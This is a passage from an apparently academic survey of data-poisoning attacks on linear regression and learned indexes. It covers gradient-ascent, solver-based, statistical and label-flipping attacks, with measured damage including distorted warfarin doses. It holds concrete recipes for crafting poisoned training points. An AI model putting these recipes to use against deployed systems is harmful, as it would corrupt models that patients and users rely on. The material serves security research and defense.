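| Best position | (0.97, 1) | 0.5146 | 0.000071 |

The first step multiplies the damage by 3.6. The second would raise the response to 1.24, so the attacker cuts it back to 1. After that, only changes to the feature can increase the damage, and the gains shrink quickly. Jagielski and colleagues stop their search when a full pass changes the objective by less than 0.00001. That rule would end this search after the third step, at 96 percent of the maximum.

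### The algorithm

Jagielski and colleagues' attack repeats such steps for many points:

1. Choose $p$ starting points, fit the model to clean and poisoned data together, and record the objective $W$.
2. Take one poisoning point, compute its gradient and search along that direction for a step that increases $W$. If a step makes no progress, multiply its length by 0.75 and try again.
3. Project the point into the permitted range by replacing any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1.
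4. Refit the model to all $n+p$ points, and go on to the next poisoning point.
5. After the last point, compare $W$ with its value before the pass. Stop if the two differ by less than 0.00001, and otherwise begin another pass.

Jagielski and colleagues chose the initial step length by trying seven values between 0.01 and 1 on data with 20 percent poison and keeping the one that raised the MSE most. Every pass revisits every poisoning point. Xiao and colleagues, whose algorithm has the same structure, note that this lets early points adjust to later ones, unlike a greedy attack that adds points one by one and never changes them again. On a machine with many processor cores, Jagielski and colleagues let each core handle a different point, so the attack can update several points based on the same fitted model instead of one at a time.

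### Three choices: BGD and OptP

The algorithm does not specify where the points start, which of their coordinates may move, or which data the attacker uses to measure the error. The attacker has more options for the first two in regression than in classification, where the attacker copies some training points, flips their labels and then moves only the features.

Jagielski and colleagues start gradient ascent from copies of random training points and use one of two rules to change their responses. Inverse flipping replaces $y$ by $1-y$, and boundary flipping rounds $1-y$ to 0 or 1. If the clean points lie around the line $f(x)$, inverse flipping puts the copies around $1-f(x)$, whose weights have the opposite sign, so the two sets together flatten the fitted line. But it barely changes a response near the middle of the range (0.45 becomes 0.55). Boundary flipping turns the same response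 into 1, which fits the earlier result that the most damaging responses are zeros and ones. Jagielski and colleagues also tried many ways of choosing the starting features and were surprised to find no significant improvement over picking training points at random.

The attacker can move the features alone or the features and the response together. Moving both can make a badly placed point useful to the attack. Suppose that most of the poison in the one-feature example has pulled the line up, while one point at $(1,0)$ pulls it down. If that point's response has to stay at 0, the gradient $u\,(0-2\theta x_c)$ drives its feature toward 0, where the point has no leverage and neither hinders nor helps the attack. If the response can move as well, it rises until the point crosses the line and starts pulling it up. Moving both adds little if the responses already start at the ends of the range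 that help the attack.

The attacker's objective can be the error on the clean training points plus the learner's penalty, or the error on a separate validation set without the penalty. Xiao and colleagues chose the training error because it doesn't require the attacker to collect more data. But when there are many features and few points, some combinations of features may hardly vary in the training sample. A large error in their weights then adds almost nothing to the training error but can add a good deal to the error on new points, which a validation set can reveal.

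The baseline attack, BGD (short for "baseline gradient descent", although it uses gradient ascent), adapts the method of Xiao and colleagues to regression. It uses inverse flipping, moves only the features and maximizes the training objective. OptP refers to whichever combination of the three choices did the most damage to a given model on a given dataset, so the algorithm varies between experiments. The tests covered ridge regression and LASSO on three datasets (warfarin doses, loan interest rates and house prices). Of the six best combinations, five used boundary flipping, five used joint movement, and three used each objective. OptP did more damage than BGD in these tests, partly because it was selected as the best of several configurations, while BGD's configuration was fixed. A real attacker would have to make the same selection on the data at hand, without seeing the victim's test error.

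Wen and colleagues keep the search and change the objective. Their attack, Nopt, maximizes

$$E = \left|\frac{L(D_{\text{tr}}\cup D_p)}{L(D_{\text{tr}})} - \frac{N}{n}\right|,$$

where $L$ adds up the squared residuals. If the poisoning points followed the same pattern as the clean ones, the loss would grow in proportion to the number of points and $E$ would be near zero. Unlike the earlier objectives, $E$ includes the residuals of the poisoning points themselves, and this can reward the wrong thing. Five points at $(1,1)$ and five at $(1,0)$ have large residuals and would score highly in the one-feature example (with a little noise added, so that the clean loss is not zero), yet they leave the fit exactly where it was. A high $E$ therefore doesn't guarantee a high error on clean data, which has to be measured separately.

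### Local optima and impossible points

The attacker's problem is generally non-convex, even when the learner's problem is convex, so gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum when a more damaging position exists elsewhere. In the example with ten poisoning points, the points end at $(1,0)$ if they all start below the clean line, and at the slightly more damaging $(0.81, 1)$ if they all start above it. Gradient ascent can't move them from one position to the other because every path between the two passes through less damaging positions.

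Gradient ascent on the training error also cannot start when the poisoned fit coincides with the clean least-squares fit. The training error is then at its minimum, so $g$ and the gradient for every poisoning point are zero. This happens if all the poisoning points start on the clean line or if their effects on the fit cancel. Flipping the responses makes such a start unlikely. Measuring the error on a validation set also helps, because the clean fit rarely minimizes the validation error exactly.

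It is hard to say how far local optima fall short of the global optimum in practice. Biggio and colleagues computed the whole error surface for a two-dimensional example and found that their search reached a good local maximum, but nobody can map that surface with hundreds of features. Random starting features do about as well as carefully chosen ones, which suggests that many starting points lead to similar damage, but there could still be much better solutions that none of them reach. Mei and Zhu note that bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) had difficulty certifying a global optimum even with a solver designed to do so. The damage that gradient ascent achieves is therefore a lower bound on the damage an attacker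 could do.

Projection into $[0,1]$ keeps every value within range but doesn't make the point plausible. Suppose a house's neighborhood is coded as a set of 0/1 columns. Gradient ascent treats these columns as continuous and may produce a house that is 0.4 in one neighborhood and 0.7 in another, which a simple validity check would catch. For discrete features, Xiao and colleagues propose using the gradient only to choose which features to try changing. The attacker takes the features with the largest gradient entries, tries moving each one separately to its next permitted value, keeps the change that raises the objective most, and repeats. This produces valid points but requires many more refits.

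### The cost of refitting, and reverse-mode differentiation

Each pass of the algorithm refits the model at least once per poisoning point, and every trial step in a line search needs another refit. With 467 clean training points and a poisoning rate of $\varepsilon = 0.20$, there are 117 poisoning points, so each pass needs at least 117 refits. On the house-price data, OptP took about 337 seconds for ridge regression and 408 for LASSO. Those running times are practical for an attacker, but the method scales badly to models that take hours to train.

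The implicit gradient is valid only at the learner's optimum, so the attacker has to train the model to convergence before each step. It also requires solving a linear system with the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a neural network with a million parameters. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues avoided both problems by differentiating through the training process, which let them attack neural networks directly.

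Their approach rests on reverse-mode differentiation, the technique behind ordinary neural network training. Suppose the learner starts at $\theta_0$ and takes $T$ steps of gradient descent,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta_t).$$

Each step depends on the poisoning points, because they are part of the training loss. The attacker runs these $T$ steps forward and then works through them in reverse. The backward pass begins with $a_T = \nabla_\theta W(\theta_T)$ and $d_T = 0$, and for $t = T-1, \dots, 0$ computes

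$$d_t = d_{t+1} - \eta\,\bigl[\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\bigr]^\top a_{t+1}, \qquad a_t = a_{t+1} - \eta\,\nabla^2_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\,a_{t+1}.$$

The vector $a_t$ measures how sensitive the final error is to the parameters at step $t$, and $d_t$ accumulates the effect of the poisoning point on the steps from $t$ onward. The gradient with respect to $x_c$ is $d_0$. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes the same procedure for poisoning points and hyperparameters together. The Hessian appears only in a product with a vector, so the full matrix is never needed. Computing this product takes about as much work as computing one more gradient. The backward pass needs the earlier parameters $\theta_t$. Muñoz-González and colleagues recover them by running the training updates in reverse, since storing them all would take too much memory for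 a large network.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use this method in their 2026 attacks on linear regression. They take 30 to 70 training steps per gradient and 50 to 120 outer steps, and they optimize the points in batches, from 19 points at once on the smallest dataset to 740 on the largest. When a batch is finished, they freeze it and start the next. Each poisoning point begins as a copy of a training point, without a flipped response. They describe the attack as injecting points in their threat model, but the algorithm overwrites clean ones, so the training set stays the same size and the number of clean points falls as poisoned points are added.

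Reverse-mode differentiation is unlikely to save computation for a linear model of this size. The paper's loan dataset has 3,361 training points and 88 features. Thirty steps forward and thirty back take roughly 35 million multiplications, while building the matrix $B$ from scratch takes about 26 million and solving the system adds less than a million. The attacker could also compute the clean part of $B$ once and reuse it. Reverse-mode differentiation is useful in the same paper's attacks on neural networks, where no closed-form fit exists. For still larger models, *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) computes gradients through entire training runs and uses them for projected ascent on poisoned samples, while *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) tests approximations of the Hessian that need less computation on poisoned image classifiers.

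Stopping after $T$ steps also changes the gradient. For a learner near its optimum with Hessian $H$, the backward pass replaces $H^{-1}g$ with the truncated sum

$$\eta\sum_{s=0}^{T-1}(I-\eta H)^s g .$$

Along a direction in which the loss has curvature $\mu$, the sum recovers a fraction $1-(1-\eta\mu)^T$ of the exact value. With the loan data settings, $\eta = 0.1$ and $T = 30$, this fraction is 96 percent when the curvature is 1, which is the average for standardized features, but only 3 percent when the curvature is 0.01. Curvature is low in directions where the features hardly vary, and a least-squares fit is most vulnerable in those directions.

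An attacker who used the truncated gradient against a fully fitted least-squares model would therefore largely overlook its weakest directions. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues avoid this mismatch because they train the victim's model with the same number of steps, starting from zero. But the same formula then applies to the victim's model, which learns only about 3 percent of its least-squares weight along a direction with curvature 0.01. Early stopping acts much like a ridge penalty here, so the models in their experiments have some protection even though $\lambda$ is zero.

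## Solving the attacker's problem with mathematical-programming solvers

Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum, so a defender who tests a model only against that attack may underestimate the worst case. The attacker can instead give the whole problem to a mathematical-programming solver, which is general software for maximizing an objective subject to equations and inequalities. Solvers such as KNITRO and Ipopt also search locally, though by different methods. Given enough time, Gurobi and SCIP can prove that no better solution exists. The attacker must first write the learner's refitting of the model as equations, because none of these solvers accepts it directly as a constraint.

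### From two levels to one

The ridge loss is convex, so a set of weights minimizes it exactly when the gradient is zero. These optimality conditions (the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker or KKT conditions, in the general case with constraints) can replace the inner problem. Let $\tilde x_j$ and $\tilde y_j$ be the features and response of the $j$-th poisoning point. As before, every point has a constant feature, $\kappa = N\lambda/2$, and the penalty skips the intercept. The attacker then solves

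$$\max_{\tilde x,\,\theta}\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i^\top\theta - y_i)^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^n (x_i^\top\theta - y_i)\,x_i + \sum_{j=1}^p (\tilde x_j^\top\theta - \tilde y_j)\,\tilde x_j + \kappa\theta = 0, \qquad 0 \le \tilde x_j \le 1 .$$

The weights are now unknowns, like the poisoned features. Gradient ascent has to refit the model after every step, whereas a solver can change the points and weights together and needs to satisfy the equation only at the end. The reformulation is exact because any $\theta$ that satisfies the equation solves the refitting problem.

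The difficulty is in the second sum, which multiplies unknowns by each other. With ten points at $(x, 1)$ in the one-feature example, the constraint reads

$$33.33\,(\theta - 0.5) + 10x\,(x\theta - 1) = 0,$$

and contains the product $x^2\theta$. Making each poisoning point's residual an extra unknown leaves only products of two unknowns, but there are many of them. With 275 features and 100 poisoning points, there are 55,000.

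A global solver handles a product $w = uv$ by branch and bound. It replaces the product with linear inequalities that enclose it and solves this easier problem, which gives an upper bound on the damage. Then it splits the ranges of $u$ and $v$ and repeats until the upper bound matches the damage from the best attack found so far. The enclosure is loose when the ranges are wide. If $u$ lies between 0 and 1 and $v$ between −1 and 1, then at $u = 0.5$ and $v = 0$ the inequalities allow $w$ to be anything from −0.5 to 0.5, although the true product is 0. If $v$ can range from −10 to 10, they allow −5 to 5. The features already have narrow ranges, but the modeler has to derive ranges for the weights.

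### Local solutions for ridge regression

*Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization* (Şuvak, Anjos and colleagues, 2021) applies the solver KNITRO to this single-level problem. (The paper first circulated as a technical report, and Costa and colleagues cite it with a 2026 date.) One version of the attack optimizes all poisoning points at once. The other optimizes them in batches, adding each batch to the training data before starting the next, which makes the solver less likely to get stuck in a poor local solution. On two datasets, both versions did more damage than a benchmark attack.

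*Generating Poisoning Attacks Against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) identifies the benchmark as a gradient attack and describes the solver's attacks as stronger "for almost all cases". Şuvak and Anjos worked on both papers, so this assessment is not independent. Some exceptions are to be expected, because both methods are local searches and neither is guaranteed to find the stronger attack every time. KNITRO's results are still useful evidence, because wherever KNITRO found a more damaging attack, gradient ascent had missed it.

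### Categorical features

Şuvak and colleagues optimized only the numerical features. They also tried treating categories as continuous numbers and rounding them afterwards, but this brought no improvement. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues instead build the categories into the problem. Each category gets its own 0/1 variable, and a constraint makes the variables of one categorical feature add up to 1:

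$$\sum_{z} b_{jz} = 1, \qquad b_{jz} \in \{0, 1\}.$$

This rules out fractional categories but makes the problem harder to solve. Gurobi found a proven optimum only for toy cases with one poisoning point and at most two features of each type. With up to three poisoning points, it took a long time to improve on its first solutions. On datasets of realistic size, it never got past the first relaxation.

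To help the solver, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues derive limits on the weights from a singular value $\sigma$ of the clean feature matrix. Singular values measure how much the features vary in each direction. The idea is that clean data hold the weights in place, so a limited number of added points can move them only so far. The published limit is

$$|w_k| \le \frac{\sigma}{\sigma^2+\lambda}\left(\lVert y\rVert_2 + \sqrt p + \frac{\sum_i y_i + p}{\sqrt{n+p}}\right).$$

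The theorem defines $\sigma$ as the largest singular value, but its proof uses the smallest, and neither is safe. Weights can become very large in directions where the features hardly vary, and the largest singular value doesn't account for those directions. The smallest is zero whenever two categorical features each have a full set of 0/1 columns, and the formula would then force every weight to be zero.

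A simpler limit on $\lVert w\rVert$ does hold. The fitted model's training loss cannot exceed that of a model that always predicts 0.5, which is at most 0.25. With the ridge loss of Jagielski and colleagues, this gives $\tfrac12\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 \le 0.25$, or $\lVert w\rVert \le 1/\sqrt{2\lambda}$. For $\lambda = 0.01$ the limit is about 7.1. An attack found with faulty limits is still valid if the experimenter measures its damage by refitting the model, but those limits may have kept the solver from finding stronger attacks.

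For realistic datasets, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues use a heuristic that alternates between the two kinds of features:

1. Put all poisoning points into the training set and let KNITRO optimize the numerical features, one batch at a time, with the other batches in place.
2. For each poisoning point, find the combination of categories with the highest weights and the one with the lowest. Switch to whichever puts the prediction further from the point's response, and keep the switch if it raises the MSE. Then refit the model.
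3. Optimize the numerical features again.

Step 2 increases a poisoning point's residual but doesn't account for its leverage, so it can miss a category that would give the point more influence. In practice, rounds after the first brought no gain.

The experiments used the house-price data (35 numerical and 19 categorical features) and the warfarin data (3 numerical and 38 categorical), with 300 training points. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues call the amount of poison a rate, but they compute it as a share of the original training points, so it corresponds to the ratio $\alpha$. The results below are test MSEs with all features, averaged over ten runs. The comparison attack is from Şuvak and colleagues.

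| Dataset | $\alpha$ | Numerical features only | Categories too | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.04 | 0.0118 | 0.0125 | 5.2% |
| House prices | 0.20 | 0.0290 | 0.0304 | 4.6% |
| Warfarin | 0.04 | 0.0041 | 0.0042 | 3.6% |
| Warfarin | 0.20 | 0.0254 | 0.0257 | 1.2% |

These are modest gains. On the warfarin data, an attacker who could adjust only three numerical features did almost as much damage as one who could also change 38 categorical ones, which suggests that the false responses cause most of the damage there. The gains also depend on the penalty $\lambda$, which was chosen for the table by cross-validation on clean data. With $\lambda$ set to 0.1, which Guedes-Ayala and colleagues describe as a decrease, the gain in test MSE on the house-price data was between 11 and 31 percent. A weaker penalty leaves more directions poorly determined, and the attacker can exploit them.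 The full attack took 18 to 23 minutes on a laptop for house prices and 34 to 44 minutes for warfarin.

All of these attacks set the responses by boundary flipping and then hold them fixed. Zeros and ones are the right values to consider, but boundary flipping may assign them to the wrong points. With 60 poisoning points there are $2^{60}$, or about $10^{18}$, possible assignments, and the experiments try one per starting set. A proven optimum over the features may therefore not be optimal for an attacker who also chooses the responses.

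### One point and one weight

With a narrower goal, the attacker's problem can have an exact solution. Li and colleagues let the attacker add one point in order to change one weight as much as possible, with a budget $\eta$ on the length of the point's combined vector of features and response. Their model has no intercept. By the rank-one update, weight $k$ changes by

$$\Delta_k = \frac{(a^\top x_0)\,(y_0 - x_0^\top\hat\theta)}{1 + x_0^\top A^{-1}x_0},$$

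where $a$ is the $k$-th column of $A^{-1}$. Scaling up the whole point always increases the size of the change, so the best point uses the full budget. The 1 in the denominator then equals $(\lVert x_0\rVert^2 + y_0^2)/\eta^2$. This turns $\Delta_k$ into a ratio of two quadratic forms, whose largest and smallest values are eigenvalues that standard software computes directly. Li and colleagues obtain the same optimum through duality and write it out in closed form. It is a global optimum for any number of features, and it carries over to ridge regression with a small change to $A$.

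In the one-feature example with $\eta = \sqrt2$, the length of the point $(1,1)$, the formula gives a maximum increase in slope of 0.018 and a maximum decrease of 0.047. The decrease is about three times the largest decrease that a single point in the unit square can cause. It requires a point near $(1.2, -0.74)$, which a simple range check would reject. The closed form therefore solves the problem with an energy budget but not the box-constrained problem.

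Li and colleagues tested the attack on 536 days of Istanbul stock returns, which the model predicts from seven international indexes. One added point changed the targeted weight far more than the best of 10,000 random points with the same budget. The point looked like an outlier, but the attacker can replace it with 16 copies, each scaled down to a quarter of its length. The fit stays exactly the same because the copies' total contribution to the least-squares equations equals that of the original point. This substitution would fail in a model with an intercept, since the constant feature has to stay at 1 in every copy.

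Changing one weight while keeping the others nearly fixed is harder, because the objective becomes a ratio of fourth-degree polynomials. Li and colleagues solve it with a sequence of convex relaxations, which quickly reached the global optimum in their examples. They prove less about an attacker who adds a rank-one matrix to all the features. If that attacker's budget reaches the smallest singular value of the feature matrix, the damage is unbounded, because the change can remove the direction in which the features vary least. With a smaller budget, their algorithm provably converges only to a critical point, which need not be the global optimum.

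### Regression on the positions of database keys

The attacker's problem is also solvable for learned indexes, which are used in databases. A learned index stores sorted keys and uses a regression model to predict a key's position from its value, then searches nearby for its exact position. Larger prediction errors make this search longer. The model approximates the keys' cumulative distribution function, with the key as its only feature and the key's rank as the response. An attacker who inserts a key cannot choose its response, but the insertion raises the rank of every larger key by one.

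In *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026) study attackers who insert unused integers between the smallest and largest keys. They measure the MSE on all the keys, including the inserted ones. They prove that the most damaging single key is always next to an existing one, because the error within each gap rises, falls, or falls and then rises. The attacker therefore only has to check the ends of the gaps, which takes time proportional to the number of keys.

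A greedy attack, which repeatedly adds the best single key, does not always find the best set. In the paper's example, the keys are 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, and the MSE is 0.128. The greedy attack inserts 12 and then 10, which raises the MSE to 0.560. Inserting 37 and 38 instead raises it to 0.602, even though neither is the best single choice.

Sato and colleagues prove that in an optimal attack every inserted key touches an existing key, either directly or through other inserted ones. This makes exact search possible for small cases, but with 50 keys, their formula gives about 88 million combinations for 5 insertions and about 39 trillion for 10. In 3,000 cases small enough to solve exactly, the greedy attack always reached at least 93.3 percent of the optimal MSE. They also compute an upper bound on the MSE any attack can reach, which was never more than 9.2 percent above the optimum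 in those cases. These results are reassuring about greedy search in one dimension, but they provide little evidence about regression with hundreds of features and freely chosen responses.

### Changing only the responses

An attacker who can alter only the responses of existing points faces an easier problem in ridge regression. The refitted weights are a linear function of the responses, so the error on clean data is a quadratic function of the changes. Maximizing this error under a limit on the sum of squared changes is a trust-region problem, which standard methods solve to global optimality even though it is not convex.

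The example in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* uses the elastic net, whose absolute-value penalty breaks this linearity. Under certain conditions, the paper's algorithm provably approaches stationary points, but not necessarily the global optimum. On synthetic data with 50 features and 100 training points, the attack raised the error on the attacker's validation set from 8.48 to about 17, while the best of 2,000 random changes within the same budget raised it to 11.3. On separate test data, the error was about 13.4 with the attack and 10.7 with the random changes, so the attack kept much of its advantage on data not used to optimize it. Random search is a weak baseline with 100 responses to change, since few random directions come close to the most damaging one.

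### How much worse the worst case could be

A stronger attack raises only the lower bound on the worst-case damage, so a defender also needs an upper bound to know how much worse an attack could be. Costa and colleagues try to compute one for logistic regression, where the refit equations contain the sigmoid function that turns scores into probabilities. They replace the sigmoid terms with a single convex inequality and absorb the poisoned features into new variables, leaving only products of two unknowns as nonconvex terms. Within an hour, SCIP produced much tighter upper bounds for this formulation than for the direct one, although proving global optimality remained difficult.

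The extra limits on the variables considerably narrowed the ranges for the clean points but barely narrowed those for the poisoning points. In 24 of 32 test cases, the range of a poisoning point's score did not shrink. The change of variables also relies on a factor that is always positive in logistic regression. In ridge regression, the corresponding factor is the residual, which can be positive or negative, so the method would need some adaptation.

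The results so far differ widely in what they establish and at what size:

| Attacker's problem | Status of the solution | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge, mixed features (Guedes-Ayala and colleagues) | proven global optimum | 1 poisoning point, at most 2 features of each type |
| Ridge, mixed features (Guedes-Ayala and colleagues) | heuristic | up to 60 poisoning points, 54 features before encoding |
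| One weight, one added point (Li and colleagues) | proven global optimum | any |
| One inserted key (Sato and colleagues) | proven global optimum | any |
| Several inserted keys (Sato and colleagues) | global optimum by exhaustive search | small cases only |
| Responses only, elastic net | stationary point | 50 features, 50 to 250 training points |
| Logistic regression (Costa and colleagues) | local attacks with upper bounds | up to 57 features, 1,380 training points |

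For ridge regression of realistic size, comparing the refitted model with a constant prediction of 0.5 gives a crude upper bound on the MSE an attack can cause on the clean training points. The refitted model's total squared error on all $n+p$ points is at most $(n+p)/4$, so its MSE on the clean points is at most $(1+\alpha)/4$, or 0.30 when $\alpha = 0.20$. The strongest attack that Guedes-Ayala and colleagues found on the full house-price data reached 0.029 on the same measure. The true maximum therefore lies between 0.029 and 0.30, and a local solver cannot lower the upper bound.

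## Measured damage: optimized points, simple rules and random outliers

Jagielski and colleagues measured the damage their attacks did on three public datasets: warfarin doses for about 5,700 patients, interest rates of loans on the Lending Club platform, and sale prices of 1,460 houses. After preprocessing, the datasets had 167, 89 and 275 features. The researchers took 1,400 records from each and split them evenly into training, validation and test sets. The poisoning rate $\varepsilon$ ran from 0.04 to 0.20 in steps of 0.04, and every result is an average over five runs.

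### Gradient attacks on house prices and loans

The most detailed figures are for LASSO. The table below gives the test MSE for different combinations of the attacker's three choices. The first row is BGD, the baseline attack.

| Starting responses | Attack moves | Error measured on | Houses, ε = 0.12 | Houses, ε = 0.20 | Loans, ε = 0.12 | Loans, ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| inverse flip (BGD) | features | training data | 0.034 | 0.054 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
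| boundary flip | features | training data | 0.080 | 0.172 | 0.028 | 0.033 |
| inverse flip | both | training data | 0.040 | 0.052 | 0.026 | 0.029 |
| boundary flip | both | training data | 0.080 | 0.172 | 0.029 | 0.032 |
| inverse flip | both | validation data | 0.369 | 0.369 | – | – |
| boundary flip | both | validation data | – | – | 0.030 | 0.038 |

On the house data at $\varepsilon = 0.20$, the best variant reached 0.369, compared with 0.054 for BGD. Jagielski and colleagues report this factor of 6.83 as their best improvement over the baseline. They attribute it to boundary flipping in the text, but their tables list inverse flipping for this case. At $\varepsilon = 0.12$ the same two attacks differ by a factor of 10.9, because BGD is weaker there. On the loan data the best variant beat BGD by a factor of only 1.4.

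An MSE of 0.369 is worse than that of a constant guess of 0.5. It also exceeds the earlier bound of $(1+\alpha)/4$ on the model's MSE on its own clean training points, which holds for LASSO too and equals 0.3125 at $\varepsilon = 0.20$. The poisoned model is therefore less accurate on new houses than on the clean houses in its training set, as expected if the attack exploits directions that hardly matter for the training data. The MSE is the same at 12, 16 and 20 percent poison, so this attack seems to have reached its limit by 12 percent.

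The largest increase over an unpoisoned model was a factor of 155.7. If that figure comes from the same experiment, the clean model's MSE was about 0.0024. For ridge regression on the house data, the factor was 60.22. These ratios depend heavily on how well the model fits before the attack. An extra MSE of 0.02 multiplies a clean error of 0.0024 by more than nine but only doubles a clean error of 0.02. The loan data do not follow a linear pattern well, and Jagielski and colleagues note that the error there was already high without poison. They suggest that attacks also do less in such cases because the clean points are already widely scattered, leaving less room to place poison far from them.

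### What happened to the warfarin doses

To show what an MSE means for patients, Jagielski and colleagues compared the doses that the models predicted before and after an OptP attack at $\varepsilon = 0.20$. Without poison, the median predicted dose was 30 milligrams a week. Their results are quantiles, which translate as follows:

| Share of patients | Ridge: dose changes by at least | LASSO: dose changes by at least |
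|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 37% |
| 75% | 88% | 93% |
| 50% | 151% | 139% |
| 25% | 274% | 224% |
| 10% | 460% | 359% |

Jagielski and colleagues wrongly describe the LASSO figures as averages in their text. They write, for example, that 75 percent of patients had their doses changed "by an average of 93.49%", but 93.49 percent is the smallest change in that group, so the average must be higher. They also call 359 percent a maximum, although a tenth of patients had larger changes and the corresponding figure for ridge regression is 460 percent. The correct reading makes the attack look more damaging than their summary does. At $\varepsilon = 0.08$, half of the patients still had their doses changed by about 75 percent or more.

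Clinicians would probably reject a model that more than doubles the dose for half its patients as soon as they compared its doses with real prescriptions. A smaller distortion that passes this check could be more dangerous to patients.

### StatP: corners drawn from a fitted Gaussian

StatP is the fast corner-picking attack of Jagielski and colleagues. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the mean and covariance of the training features, and draw points from a Gaussian distribution with those values.
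2. Round every feature to 0 or 1.
3. Ask the model for its prediction at each rounded point.
4. Set the response to 0 or 1, whichever is further from the prediction.

StatP does not refit the model at any point. The attacker needs rough knowledge of the data and the ability to query the model, but does not need to know the training points, the weights or the type of regression.

Jagielski and colleagues describe StatP's points as similar in distribution to the training data, but rounding the features to 0 or 1 removes much of the similarity. Suppose a numerical feature has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A Gaussian draw exceeds 0.5 only about once in 740 times, so nearly every StatP point has a 0 there, although a 1 would have far more leverage. Rounding distorts category columns less. A column that equals 1 for a tenth of the clean points has a standard deviation of 0.3, and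 about 9 percent of the draws round to 1. But StatP can still place a house in two neighborhoods, or in none.

OptP usually did more damage than StatP, but StatP beat OptP by 11 percent with LASSO on the loan data and by 40 percent, its largest margin, with ridge regression on the PDF malware data. With ridge regression on the loan and warfarin data, the two were about equal. OptP had little room to improve on BGD in the malware test because, with responses of only 0 and 1, the two ways of flipping coincide and moving the response adds nothing. Since OptP was already the best of several configurations, each win for StatP shows that gradient ascent had missed a more damaging set of points, as the solver-based attacks of Guedes-Ayala and colleagues also show.

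StatP took about a tenth of a second on the house data, while OptP took more than five minutes. On the loan data with LASSO, StatP took about a hundredth of a second and OptP took 160 seconds.

Comparing StatP with BGD helps show the value of gradients, but Jagielski and colleagues report the comparison inconsistently. The captions to their ridge regression and LASSO plots describe StatP as more effective than BGD, while the text lists BGD among the attacks that generally outperform StatP. If the captions are right, a rule that uses no gradients did more damage than a gradient attack that started from badly chosen responses.

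### Attacks computed on substitute data

Jagielski and colleagues also tested both attacks with substitute data. The table gives the resulting MSE divided by the MSE of the same attack computed on the real training data.

| Dataset | OptP, LASSO | OptP, ridge | StatP, LASSO | StatP, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | 1.09 | 1.30 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Loans | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| Houses | 1.78 | 0.48 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

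Most of the ratios are close to 1, so hiding the training set offers little protection when the attacker has a good sample from the same source. The exception is the house data, where the attack with OptP lost half its effect on ridge regression and gained 78 percent on LASSO. The house data have the most features per training point, so the directions in which the fit is weakest can differ a lot between samples.

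Five of the six OptP ratios are above 1, even though an attacker who knows the training data could always use the substitute points instead. One explanation is that OptP stops at local optima, and a different sample sometimes leads it to a better one. Another is that points tuned to one training sample exploit quirks of that sample that do not carry over to the test data. With five runs and no error bars, some of the differences may also be due to chance.

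The ratios compare total errors rather than the increases caused by the attack, which makes transfer look better where the clean error is high. If an attack raised the MSE from a clean value of 0.020 to 0.030, but only to 0.025 when transferred, the ratio would be 0.83 even though transfer had halved the increase.

### Flip: real features with false responses

StatP works poorly against nonlinear models. Müller and colleagues explain that real points rarely have all their features at the corners, so a flexible model can fit StatP's points there and the real data elsewhere. In their tests, 10 percent of StatP poison raised a neural network's error only from 0.051 to 0.055. (They label this as MSE, but most of their models have a clean MSE of around 0.003, so it is probably the mean absolute error.)

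Their own attack, Flip, attaches false responses to real features, so no poisoned point describes an impossible house or patient. For every point in a substitute dataset, the attacker computes the distance from its response to the further end of the permitted range. Flip keeps the points with the largest distances and moves their responses to that further end, leaving their features unchanged. For example, a patient whose true dose is near the bottom of the range is recorded with the highest permitted dose. Flip requires no queries, gradients or knowledge of the model.

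The selection step also helps the attack when most responses in a dataset are low. Nearly all of the selected points then move from the bottom to the top, so their residuals have the same sign and do not cancel.

Müller and colleagues tested Flip on 26 datasets, including the three from 2018, with four linear and three nonlinear regressors. They used a quarter of each dataset as the attacker's substitute data, 60 percent for training and 15 percent for testing. They tuned the regressors by cross-validation on the poisoned data, as an unsuspecting user would. Averaged over the datasets, 4 percent of poison doubled the MSE of most regressors, and the error grew roughly linearly up to 10 percent. The exceptions were Huber regression and support vector regression, whose losses limit the influence of large residuals.

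Flip did more damage than StatP on average across all seven regressors. Three of these are nonlinear, and StatP hardly works against them, so the average doesn't show that Flip is the stronger attack on linear regression. The experiments did not include OptP.

The warfarin case study added 2 percent poison and measured the mean absolute error and the number of patients whose predicted dose was acceptable, meaning within 20 percent of the right one.

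| Model | Clean error | Error with 2% poison | Fall in acceptable doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 8.49 | 10.99 | 22% |
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 22% |
| Elastic net | 8.52 | 11.07 | 21% |
| Kernel ridge | 8.41 | 10.98 | 21% |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 11% |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 14% |
| Huber | 8.40 | 8.46 | −1% |

With ordinary ridge regression and LASSO, poisoning caused about one in five patients who would have received an acceptable dose to receive an unacceptable one. These errors are far smaller than those in the 2018 case study, but the attack used a tenth as much poisoned data, about the amount an average contributor supplied.

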